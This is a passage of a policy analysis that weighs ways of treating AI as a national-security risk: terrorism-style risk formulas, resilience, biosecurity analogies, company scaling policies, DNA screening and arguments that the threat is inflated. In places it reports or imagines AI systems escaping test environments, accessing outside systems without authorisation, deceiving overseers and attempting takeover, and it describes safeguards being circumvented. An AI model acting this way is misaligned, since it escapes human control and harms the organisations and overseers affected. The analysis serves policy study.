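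They argue for concentrating on chips because few companies can make them and because computing power largely determines how capable a model is. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power developers use to create a model and its scores on standard tests. That is a good reason to control chips if the worry is a hostile group building its own frontier model. It is less relevant to a group that downloads a finished model, because running one takes far less computing power than creating it. Fishman's drones would not need an advanced data centre.

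Anyone who has a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run the model without its developer's supervision and remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect weights against terrorists and against employees who might leak them on principle. They do not try to keep out the best state spies, because they argue that doing so could take years and would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

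For models that people use through a company, the plan relies on several layers of safeguards. Developers would train the models to refuse dangerous requests and would filter their inputs and outputs. The government would test these safeguards, partly because much of the knowledge about weapons is secret. Developers would also be presumed partly responsible in law if someone used their model to cause great harm.

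Fishman disagrees with the last point. He wants Congress to punish people who adapt models for violence, without adding to the liability of the companies that made the models. Adapting a model on behalf of a listed terrorist organisation, for example, would count as material support for terrorism. Prison is a weak deterrent for someone who expects to die in his attack, but a law like this would let police arrest him before he attacks. Liability gives developers a reason to look for problems early. A country could adopt both measures, and each could be useful.

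The last tool is hardening, which means making targets more difficult to damage. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors after 2001. The nearest AI counterpart is repairing software before attackers find the flaws, which was the purpose of Project Glasswing and much of Trump's June order. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other signatories called for urgent action against AI-driven cyber attacks (Sabin, 2026, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*). IAPS warns that giving defenders a model early helps only if they also get information fast enough to fix flaws before attackers use them. To counter drones, Fishman suggests electronic jamming and discreet physical barriers at likely targets.

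### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

A government can't pay for every measure, so it needs a way to compare them. The standard formula in terrorism analysis is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Several methods for deciding which American infrastructure to protect are based on the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence (Cox, 2008, *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*). Threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack in a given period, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does.

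Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance each year that a group attempts a biological attack, an attempt has a 2% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people. The risk is 0.10 × 0.02 × 100,000, or 200 expected deaths a year. If an AI model doubles the chance of success to 4%, expected deaths rise to 400 a year.

"Expected" here means a long-run average. With the original numbers, nobody would die in 499 years out of 500, and 100,000 people would die in the other one. This helps explain why officials find such risks hard to budget for, since a programme that prevents the attack looks the same, year after year, as one that does nothing.

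The formula also shows which term each tool affects. Intelligence and watchlists mostly reduce the number of attempts. Control of materials and some hardening make an attempt less likely to succeed. Stockpiles of medicine reduce deaths. If AI doubled the chance of success but better intelligence halved the chance of an attempt, the risk would return to 200. Because the terms multiply, AI could do a lot of harm by making each moderately worse. Doubling all three would give 1,600 expected deaths a year.

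### What the formula hides

Unlike earthquakes, terrorists react to defences. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example that can be read as a choice between two ports. A terrorist can attack only one of them. His plan for port A has a 30% chance of success, and his plan for port B has 60%. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The government can cut the deaths to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at both.

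Under a simple analysis, the attacker will choose port B, so the government should spend everything there. But splitting the money between the ports can save more lives if he can find out in advance whether the plan for port B will work. Suppose there is a 60% chance he learns that it will and goes ahead, and a 40% chance he learns that it won't and attacks port A instead, with a 30% chance of success. Defending only port B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the money saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). His research also raises the overall chance of a successful attack from 60% to 72%.

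An AI model that helps a terrorist check his plans could stop him from wasting his only attempt on a bad one, even if it doesn't improve any single plan.

*Danger Zone*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, disputes part of this criticism. It argues that attackers can exploit a government's estimates only if they know them, and that the criticism, taken to its logical conclusion, would rule out estimating probabilities at all. This is a fair answer to some of Brown and Cox's other examples, in which the terrorist has seen the government's ranking of likely attacks and picks one from the middle, but not to their ports example, in which the terrorist never sees the government's figures.

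The terms of the formula can also affect each other, because more people may attempt an attack if it is easier. In the invented example, if doubling the chance of success also raised the chance of an attempt from 10% to 15%, the expected deaths would be 600 instead of 400.

A second weakness is that the small probabilities are often guesses. *Danger Zone* says the probability of an attack usually comes from an analyst's "best guess" or from a complicated formula that hides further assumptions. Suppose one analyst puts the chance of an attempt at 1% and the chance of success at 0.2%, while another puts them at 20% and 5%. With the same 100,000 deaths, the first gets 2 expected deaths a year and the second gets 1,000. Neither estimate is obviously unreasonable, because there have been too few attacks of this kind to tell. The National Academies warned the Department of Homeland Security that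 errors in using such tools can sometimes invalidate the results.

*Danger Zone* recommends Bayesian methods, in which an analyst states a starting estimate openly and revises it as evidence arrives. This is more honest than giving a single unexplained number, though evidence about very rare attacks accumulates slowly. Brown and Cox would instead have a government consider the whole range of plausible probabilities and choose the defence whose worst result is least bad. That approach suits AI better while the range is so wide, but it can be expensive if the worst case is very unlikely.

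The formula works least well for accidents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* applies it to AI and defines threat as "who acts and why". When an AI agent does damage while doing an ordinary job, an analyst who looks only for hostile intent will set the threat to zero, and because the formula multiplies its terms, the risk will also be zero. The analyst could instead use a failure rate, as engineers do for pumps and valves. But some AI agents, unlike pumps and valves, look for another way to proceed when they are blocked.

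### Resilience, from civil defence to AI

Jackson's approach avoids much of this difficulty, because most of his measures work even if no one knows who or what caused the harm. He borrows from Cold War civil defence, which prepared the public for nuclear war, and from the efforts to protect infrastructure after 2001. He is concerned less with terrorists than with "normal AI accidents", which he expects to happen. He adapts the phrase from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with many parts that interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. Adding fast AI agents to such systems probably makes the interactions harder to predict and leaves even less time for correction.

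He has suggestions at every level, many of them simple:

- People who let an AI agent manage their money should keep some in an account it cannot reach.
- Companies should limit how fast agents can act and what they can change, and should be able to stop them.
- Power and water operators should keep the ability to run their systems without AI.
- Data centres should be able to shut down one customer's faulty AI without cutting off everyone else.
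- Local officials should find out before an emergency whether they have the legal power to disconnect a data centre.

Jackson also answers supporters of speed. A country that gets advanced AI first benefits from it but also bears the costs of accidents, and its long-run gain depends on the benefits minus those costs. In his illustration, a country that comes second but has costs 5% lower eventually overtakes the one that came first.

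The strength of this argument depends on how large the costs are. Suppose AI brings a country benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost it 95, for a net gain of 5. A country with costs 5% lower would gain 9.75, nearly twice as much, and would make up a two-year delay in a little over two years. If accidents cost only 20, the first country would gain 80 a year and the second 81, and making up the same delay would take 160 years. Resilience can therefore decide the race only if AI accidents are very expensive. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when costs are low, and he regards it partly as insurance because we don't know which future we will get.

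Companies may also buy too little protection. After 2001, researchers noticed that a business that paid to protect itself could still suffer because a supplier or neighbour had not, which made paying less attractive. AI agents that work across many companies' systems create the same problem. Jackson suggests that businesses cooperate or that governments take the lead, and that clearer rules on liability and insurance could make protection worth the cost. Insurers may need persuading, since many people feared after the September 11 attacks that insurers would stop covering terrorism.

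## The case for treating AI as a biosecurity and pandemic problem

Scientists still disagree about whether the virus behind COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory, but hospitals needed tests, vaccines and spare beds in either case. People who compare AI with pandemics want governments to plan for AI disasters whatever the cause. If an AI agent disrupts a power grid, the operator has to disconnect the agent and restore power, even though it may take days to learn whether a terrorist or a foreign state sent it, or whether it got in while doing an ordinary job.

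Jackson's resilience measures follow similar reasoning, but the biological model also includes rules for dangerous work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) divides these rules into biosecurity, which aims to stop people from making, obtaining or releasing harmful organisms deliberately or without permission, and biosafety, which deals with accidents in legitimate research. Pandemic preparedness limits the damage when prevention fails.

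The best argument for treating AI as a biosecurity problem is that careful people with no bad intentions can still cause disasters. In 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. A terrorist watchlist would not have prevented those deaths. In summer 2026, AI models got out of their test environments and into outside computer systems, and these cases look more like a leak than an attack.

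### Laboratory levels and company safety levels

Biology laboratories work at four biosafety levels. At level 1, students can handle harmless microbes on an open bench. At level 4, researchers who study viruses such as Ebola wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The right level depends on how easily an organism infects people, how severe the illness is and whether doctors can treat it.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced safety guidelines for genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago. The guidelines sort organisms into risk groups and rely on a biosafety committee at each institution. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the agency now wants to extend them to all biohazards while removing unnecessary administrative requirements for low-risk research.

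In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. If tests showed that a model had passed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to apply the next level's safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and California, New York and the European Union drew on them when writing their own rules.

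Level 3 is the best evidence that the approach can work. Its safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from getting chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic switched on these safeguards in May 2025. Nine months later, it judged that they had been feasible at a reasonable cost and credited the policy with pushing the company to build stronger safeguards (Anthropic, 2026).

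The thresholds worked less well. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, and its results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. The company sensibly applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to do the same.

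Microbiologists have an easier task, because they can set the level for Ebola from decades of experience with what it does to people. An AI company has to estimate what a new model can do from tests that may measure something else. Chan and colleagues write that the model may have seen similar questions during training, or may solve a problem about genetic sequences with a statistical shortcut, and that even an excellent written answer may not predict success in a laboratory.

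Anthropic had also left level 4 and above largely undefined. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company replaced this with two lists, one of steps it would take by itself and one of steps it thought the whole industry should take. It said it could not commit to following the second list on its own, because if a careful developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

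Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- having enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- automating research so fast that it could threaten international security

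The last two could apply even without an attacker. At each threshold, the policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that their systems are safe, instead of meeting the requirements of a fixed level. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. It publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review them in some circumstances.

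GovAI's reviewers thought it better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place promises it would not keep. They have a point, but the change also shows how much the company levels differ from the laboratory ones. A university that found level 4 too expensive would not be allowed to keep its Ebola samples under easier rules it had written itself.

### Lists, reviews and DNA orders

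Laboratory levels are only one part of biosecurity. Governments also keep lists of especially dangerous organisms, such as the US select agent list, and regulate who may possess those organisms. The nearest AI counterpart, the "covered frontier model", comes from a voluntary process.

Some dual-use experiments need a review before they start. Gain-of-function research, for example, changes an organism in ways that can make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. Scientists often do this to predict how a virus might evolve or to design a vaccine. Reviewers weigh what scientists might learn against what could go wrong.

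The nearest AI equivalent of biological review is testing before release, but it comes later. Biologists are supposed to seek approval before they create an organism, whereas officials usually test a model that a company has already built and may be using internally. A model can do damage even before release. A closer equivalent would require approval before a company trains a model. That would be much more intrusive, and reviewers would have to judge abilities that nobody can yet measure.

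Biologists can order custom DNA from manufacturers. A screening program compares each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and the company checks who the customer is. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point because a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule there.

AI companies' classifiers similarly check each request, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them, much as a DNA company might fill a sensitive order for a known laboratory. Both systems have trouble with a customer who splits a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts and takes them to different suppliers, because suppliers can catch this only if they share information about the requests they receive.

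### Preparing for the event

Pandemic preparedness has four main parts: surveillance, stockpiles, exercises and emergency powers. AI has a counterpart for each, but most are much less developed.

Health departments look for outbreaks through laboratory tests and compulsory reports from doctors. AI companies watch for abuse and odd behaviour on their own systems, but the federal government learns mostly what the companies notice and choose to report. Disease surveillance has serious faults too. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in American biological monitoring.

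Stockpiles are the hardest part to copy. A government can store smallpox vaccine for decades, but it can't store a fix for a software flaw nobody has found. It could keep spare equipment and clean copies of essential software, to go with the manual skills that Jackson wants operators to preserve. These would help against an attack or an accident, and also after a flood.

Exercises are cheaper, and Dark Winter showed in 2001 that they can hold senior officials' attention. The Canadian workshop of March 2025 came close to being such an exercise for AI, but the participants discussed possible futures and did not rehearse who would call whom or who could order a shutdown.

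The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that the government has some emergency power over AI but no settled procedure for using it. Health officials, by contrast, have laws on quarantine and unlicensed medicines that specify in advance who can do what.

Writing in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, Wasil identified the underlying problem. Under Biden's AI policy, several agencies were to test models for dangerous abilities, but nobody had said what would happen if a model failed. If the Department of Energy had found that a model could help create a new weapon of mass destruction, officials would have had to invent a response in a hurry.

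Wasil used the White House pandemic office, which Congress created after COVID-19, as his model. He liked its broad remit, which covers pandemics and "other biological threats", because an AI office with a similarly worded remit could take on dangers that no other agency was responsible for. He also liked its duty to clarify which agency does what.

He conceded that AI would be harder to prepare for. Scientists understand pathogens better than they understand frontier models, and the government confines dangerous biological work to approved facilities. Every pandemic threat also involves an organism, while AI threats range from terrorists to systems that escape control.

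An office close to the president, like the pandemic office, is useful only while the president wants to use it. By September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was urging Trump to restore the White House's capacity for biodefence. Anyone who copies the pandemic office runs the same risk of losing that capacity. Whether governments act on such offices' warnings is a separate problem.

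Planning that doesn't depend on the cause also has limits. After an AI incident, the biological approach lets officials start limiting the damage before they know the cause, but they would still need to know it to decide whether to retaliate, make an arrest or recall a model. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give a full chapter to attribution (working out who was responsible) because an attacker who expects to be caught may be deterred.

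### Three AI emergencies

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed plan of this kind. It describes three emergencies and considers how the federal government might detect, prevent or respond to each. It does not estimate their probabilities. It argues that a plausible threat to national security deserves a plan even if experts disagree about how likely it is.

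The first is loss of control. An AI system already makes a company's research two to three times faster, and the next one makes it ten times faster. Tests suggest that the new system can almost deceive the scientists overseeing it and may soon be able to break out of the software that contains it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might overtake them. Researchers start approving experiments they don't understand. Within days or months the system is far more intelligent than the best human scientists, and it eventually tries to take over. Wasil and colleagues admit the particular takeover they describe is quite unlikely.

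They suggest that the government could spot the danger early through monthly interviews with researchers at the top three to five developers, as well as model tests, company reports and whistleblowers. In the first 48 hours it should stop work on the system, secure the model's weights and bring together AI and national security experts. Later it might nationalise this kind of research and seek a treaty with China.

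In the second emergency, a developer pauses work on a similar system because its safeguards are not ready, and a foreign state steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. Nobody can recover stolen weights, so the plan focuses almost entirely on prevention. Intelligence agencies would look for signs of a planned theft, and the government might require much tighter security or move the research into a national laboratory.

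The third concerns biological weapons. A company plans to publish the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities, relying on safeguards to stop it from answering dangerous questions. Users then find a way around the safeguards.

Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, which cover:

- regular interviews with AI companies' staff, auditors based inside the companies, and a hotline run by people trained for AI emergencies
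- a government unit that forecasts dangerous abilities and alerts the president's advisers, with more training for other officials
- written plans for particular emergencies, triggers for activating them, and regular drills
- a clear division of responsibility between agencies
- stronger protection for model weights
- international talks, agreed limits and a fast way to communicate in a crisis

By late 2026 the United States had done some of this. It had announced an incident channel with China, told agencies to help companies protect their models from theft, and set up a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. But it still had no agreed triggers for action, so a drill would have little to test.

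The 48-hour plan for loss of control seems the weakest part. Officials would need the legal power to stop a company and would have to know which data centres held the system. They might also face executives whom the system had already won over. If research were moving ten times faster than usual, two days would produce roughly three weeks of normal progress. That is a strong reason to settle the legal questions beforehand, but even a good plan could be too slow.

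### How well the biological rules have worked

The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the American system "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats", though people who want to copy biosecurity sometimes write as if it were finished. The system's recent history also shows how hard it is to write good rules for dangerous research.

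Universities had prepared for a policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

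In the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), Trump told officials to end federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries with weak oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. The order covers research that could have serious consequences for society and that aims at, or achieves, any of seven outcomes. These include making an organism more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Violators can lose their federal funding immediately and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

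The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for work with these outcomes. If a project might produce one of them by accident, an independent body reviews it first and should answer within 90 days. Scientists who find that their work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. The review body can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said the rules did not apply to their work. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed guidance.

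The main dispute is over what the policy covers. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules centered on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research. A list is clear but misses any organism nobody thought to include. Judging research by its consequences can catch new dangers, but scientists may not know in advance whether the rule applies to them.

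Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight, thinks the new US policy on high-risk pathogen research could prove either too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The article also reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

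AI rules face the same choice. A threshold based on a model's size is easy to apply but can miss a small, dangerous model. Anthropic's "strong argument" can cover any danger, but it leaves developers and critics to argue about what counts. A government could combine the two by using a simple threshold to decide which models to review and having reviewers consider the consequences. Keeping the old rules in force until the new ones are ready would also help.

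The July policy also leaves a gap in its coverage of AI-assisted biology. Scientists may use a computer to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved, and the restrictions begin when they propose to make one. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy monitors AI's use in hazardous biology but does not ban it outright. The lack of a ban is defensible because the same software can help design vaccines, but it makes screening DNA orders more important.

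Nucleic acid screening has been patchy. American companies began to develop it voluntarily after scientists synthesised poliovirus in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. Trump's May 2025 order gave officials 90 days to improve the federal rules. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that they missed the deadline by 15 months.

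The policy issued on 5 November 2026 is a real improvement. Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who check every customer and every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. NIST, the standards laboratory, will test the screening programs instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. New machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that an approved program has not authorised. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

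But privately funded laboratories and companies are exempt. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also worries that someone could get around the 50-unit minimum by placing many small orders, and that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules do not cover machines already in use. AI also makes screening harder. Chan and colleagues describe research in which AI tools redesigned dangerous proteins so that existing screening programs did not reliably detect them. The researchers disclosed the flaw responsibly, and updated programs did much better, but defenders will probably have to keep finding and fixing such flaws.

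The exemption for private money matters most for AI. American biosecurity rules rely heavily on the threat of losing federal grants, which is powerful against a university. Frontier AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, so a similar rule would give the government much less control over them. Such a gap can also penalise careful companies. NTI notes that DNA suppliers with good safeguards have had to compete with others that skip them.

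Congress could fix this with a law that covers every supplier, and bills in both chambers would move toward that. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in asking for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers were asking for rules that would bind their own industry, although AI companies may find it easier to support binding rules for another industry than for their own.

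American law would still not bind other countries. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep their American customers. The same incentive could work for AI companies that want to sell in the United States, but it would do little about a foreign military's own models.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which included the anthrax plant at Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed the deaths from a leak there on contaminated meat. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats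 and could expose commercial and defence secrets.

The treaty has still been useful, because it made biological weapons illegitimate and gave other countries grounds to object to them. A treaty on dangerous AI could do the same. But without inspections, a country that kept its promise would have no good way of knowing whether its rivals had kept theirs. AI companies and armed forces would have the same reasons to keep inspectors out. Whether anyone could check compliance depends partly on the physical differences between software and pathogens.

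## The case that the threat is inflated

People who want to outrun China, stop terrorists or prepare for accidents all assume that AI adds a large danger to national security. Some sceptics think the danger is mostly old threats under a new name. Others accept that AI is dangerous but think officials worry about the wrong dangers. Both groups suspect that people call AI a security threat partly because they benefit from the label.

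### Securitisation

The academic version of this suspicion is securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book. They treated security as a status that people give to an issue. An issue gains that status when somebody with authority claims that it threatens the survival of something valuable, such as a nation, and an audience accepts the claim. The issue then moves out of ordinary politics, and the audience tolerates measures it would normally reject, such as secret programmes, emergency powers or war. This can happen whether or not the threat is real.

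Terrorism is the usual example of an inflated threat. Zwitter and de Wilde pointed out that road crashes killed about 150,000 people a year in 56 countries, while terrorists killed an average of 5,312 a year worldwide between 1994 and 2004. Governments handle the crashes with ordinary traffic laws.

*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats are easier to securitise because people have no direct experience to check the claims against. Someone who uses a chatbot at work has grounds to doubt a wild story about chatbots, but nobody has experience with a superintelligence. Security agencies can also classify information and so control much of what the public hears.

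Opponents of regulation can use the national security label too. Abiri argues that when policymakers equate leading in AI with national security, choices with several reasonable answers become yes-or-no questions about national survival. He found major AI companies using this language in their advice to the government on its AI Action Plan. Sceptics therefore have reason to question those who use the label to oppose regulation, as well as those who warn of catastrophe.

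Securitisation theory explains how AI got onto the security agenda better than it explains what governments do next, as *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) argues in a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China. American officials, for example, talk about AI in terms of dominance and survival, yet most of their 2026 measures are voluntary. The main exceptions came from the executive branch, which forced the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June and designated the company a supply chain risk, both with little public debate. The theory also sets aside whether a threat is real, so it can't show that anyone has exaggerated the threat from AI.

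### Klippenstein's reading of the agencies

In *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026), Ken Klippenstein, an independent national security journalist, tried to answer that question from official documents. He thinks everyone in the debate has an agenda. In his view, technologists get publicity by warning of bioterrorism and machine takeovers, while Trump uses a new cold war with China as a reason not to slow down. He argues that once AI counts as a national security issue, it gets the same status as nuclear weapons and the public loses its say.

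Klippenstein is also suspicious of the best-known critics. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control of AI. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said big companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. Klippenstein thinks they may be right about the companies' motives, but notes that both men promote open-weight AI, which federal licensing would hurt.

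He trusts the intelligence agencies more, even though he considers them "far from immune to threat inflation". On his reading, they think AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there". He quotes three sentences from the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment and calls them the sum total of what the agencies had to say about AI's dangers. He adds a list from the Department of Homeland Security:

- disinformation and election interference
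- cyber attacks and financial crime
- radicalisation by violent extremists
- the spread of chemical and biological knowledge
- people breaking AI's safety controls or poisoning its training data

Nearly all of these, he observes, existed before AI.

He is right about a good deal. The agencies did not mention extinction, and Gabbard (2026) told senators that AI would probably "accelerate" cyber threats, which is close to his own word, "magnifies". But his three quotations leave out other parts of the same chapter, where the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that AI and quantum computing "open up new risks" and that AI could help design weapons. Two of the three quotations are about keeping machines under control, which is hard to describe as an older threat made bigger. Gabbard's warning about machines that might act against Americans on their own doesn't fit his reading either. Even where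 AI only magnifies older threats, the combined danger could be large, because several moderate increases can multiply.

The agencies' omissions are weak evidence that the threat is inflated. Their assessment mainly covers one year and was six months old when Klippenstein wrote, and the Homeland Security list dates from September 2024. Other readers drew opposite conclusions from the 2026 assessment. Defense One reported that it raised AI to a top global threat, while The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) complained that the agencies underestimate America's adversaries. Klippenstein also cites RAND's work on catastrophic risk, but *Infinite Potential*, by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes exercises RAND has run on a "robot insurgency." Those exercises don't show that RAND expects one.

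Fifteen days after the essay appeared, Trump and six companies signed an accord in which developers are asked to stop their models from hacking in unintended ways. Mascellino links that wording to a series of disclosures, including four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. A sceptic can fairly reply that a government's reaction does not prove a danger. Trump's order of the same day, which renamed all AI "super intelligence", looks more like marketing than threat analysis. The incidents are better evidence because they happened independently of Washington's reaction. They show a kind of failure that Klippenstein's essay hardly discusses, though they did too little damage to establish that it could be catastrophic.

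Two writers at The Intercept make a different complaint, that talk of AI doom distracts from real dangers. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse lets people ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the technology industry is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger of war between nuclear powers. This is probably the criticism officials should take most seriously, because their time is limited and they can accept it without deciding how likely extinction is.

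### The Iraq war

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely because its leaders believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to al-Qaeda. Neither belief had a basis in fact. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members, according to Peter Bergen, a historian of al-Qaeda, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center.

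The fear was understandable. The anthrax letters of October 2001 included the phrase "Allah is great", so they seemed to show that terrorists were already using such weapons in America. The FBI eventually concluded that an American government scientist, acting alone, had sent them. The CIA also discovered that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, who showed him a sketch of a bomb. Vice President Dick Cheney began travelling with a biohazard suit. Bergen thinks officials would have been more sceptical if they had known how badly earlier terrorists had done with chemical and biological weapons.

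He also points out that these officials had discounted al-Qaeda before the attacks, despite CIA warnings, because they were preoccupied with hostile states. Afterwards, some of them treated terrorism as part of the threat from those states and pushed for an attack on Iraq. Someone who already blames Beijing for most dangers could make the same mistake with a runaway AI agent.

Secrecy made the error harder to correct. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 included doubts and dissents, but the Senate intelligence committee found in 2004 that the public version had left out many of them. Voters therefore saw more certainty than analysts had expressed. In a 2004 article on threat inflation, the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued that open debate failed to correct the administration's claims partly because the White House controlled the intelligence. The press and the opposition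 could not easily check it, and many people deferred to the president after September 11.

Officials also reasoned from the worst case. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was a one per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". This rule ignores the harm the response can do, since a government that goes to war whenever the chance is one per cent will be wrong about the threat 99 times out of 100.

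One informant, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the story to the United Nations. The CIA did not question him directly until 2004, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had lied to help bring down Saddam.

### Whether AI invites the same mistake

The NSA's benchmarks and the framework for testing models before release are both confidential. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. Semafor noted that nobody approves new medicines by secret methods, but suspected that the government had little to hide because it had not yet worked out how to test the models. Outsiders are still in a much better position than in 2002, when they could not visit an Iraqi laboratory. They can question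 a released model and publish what it does, though they have far less access to models still in development.

Worst-case reasoning is common too. Even a tiny chance of human extinction, multiplied by everyone alive, can seem to justify almost anything, so it matters what people use the argument for. Wasil and colleagues use it to justify written plans and drills, which waste little if the danger never comes. Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect large states to do, is far riskier. Of all the proposals in AI policy, it most resembles the 2003 decision to invade Iraq, because a president would have to judge from secret intelligence whether a foreign data centre was part of a bid for dominance.

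AI companies clearly have a stake in what they say about AI risk. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning can make the product seem more impressive, because only a very powerful technology could be so dangerous. It may also be a legal precaution, since companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

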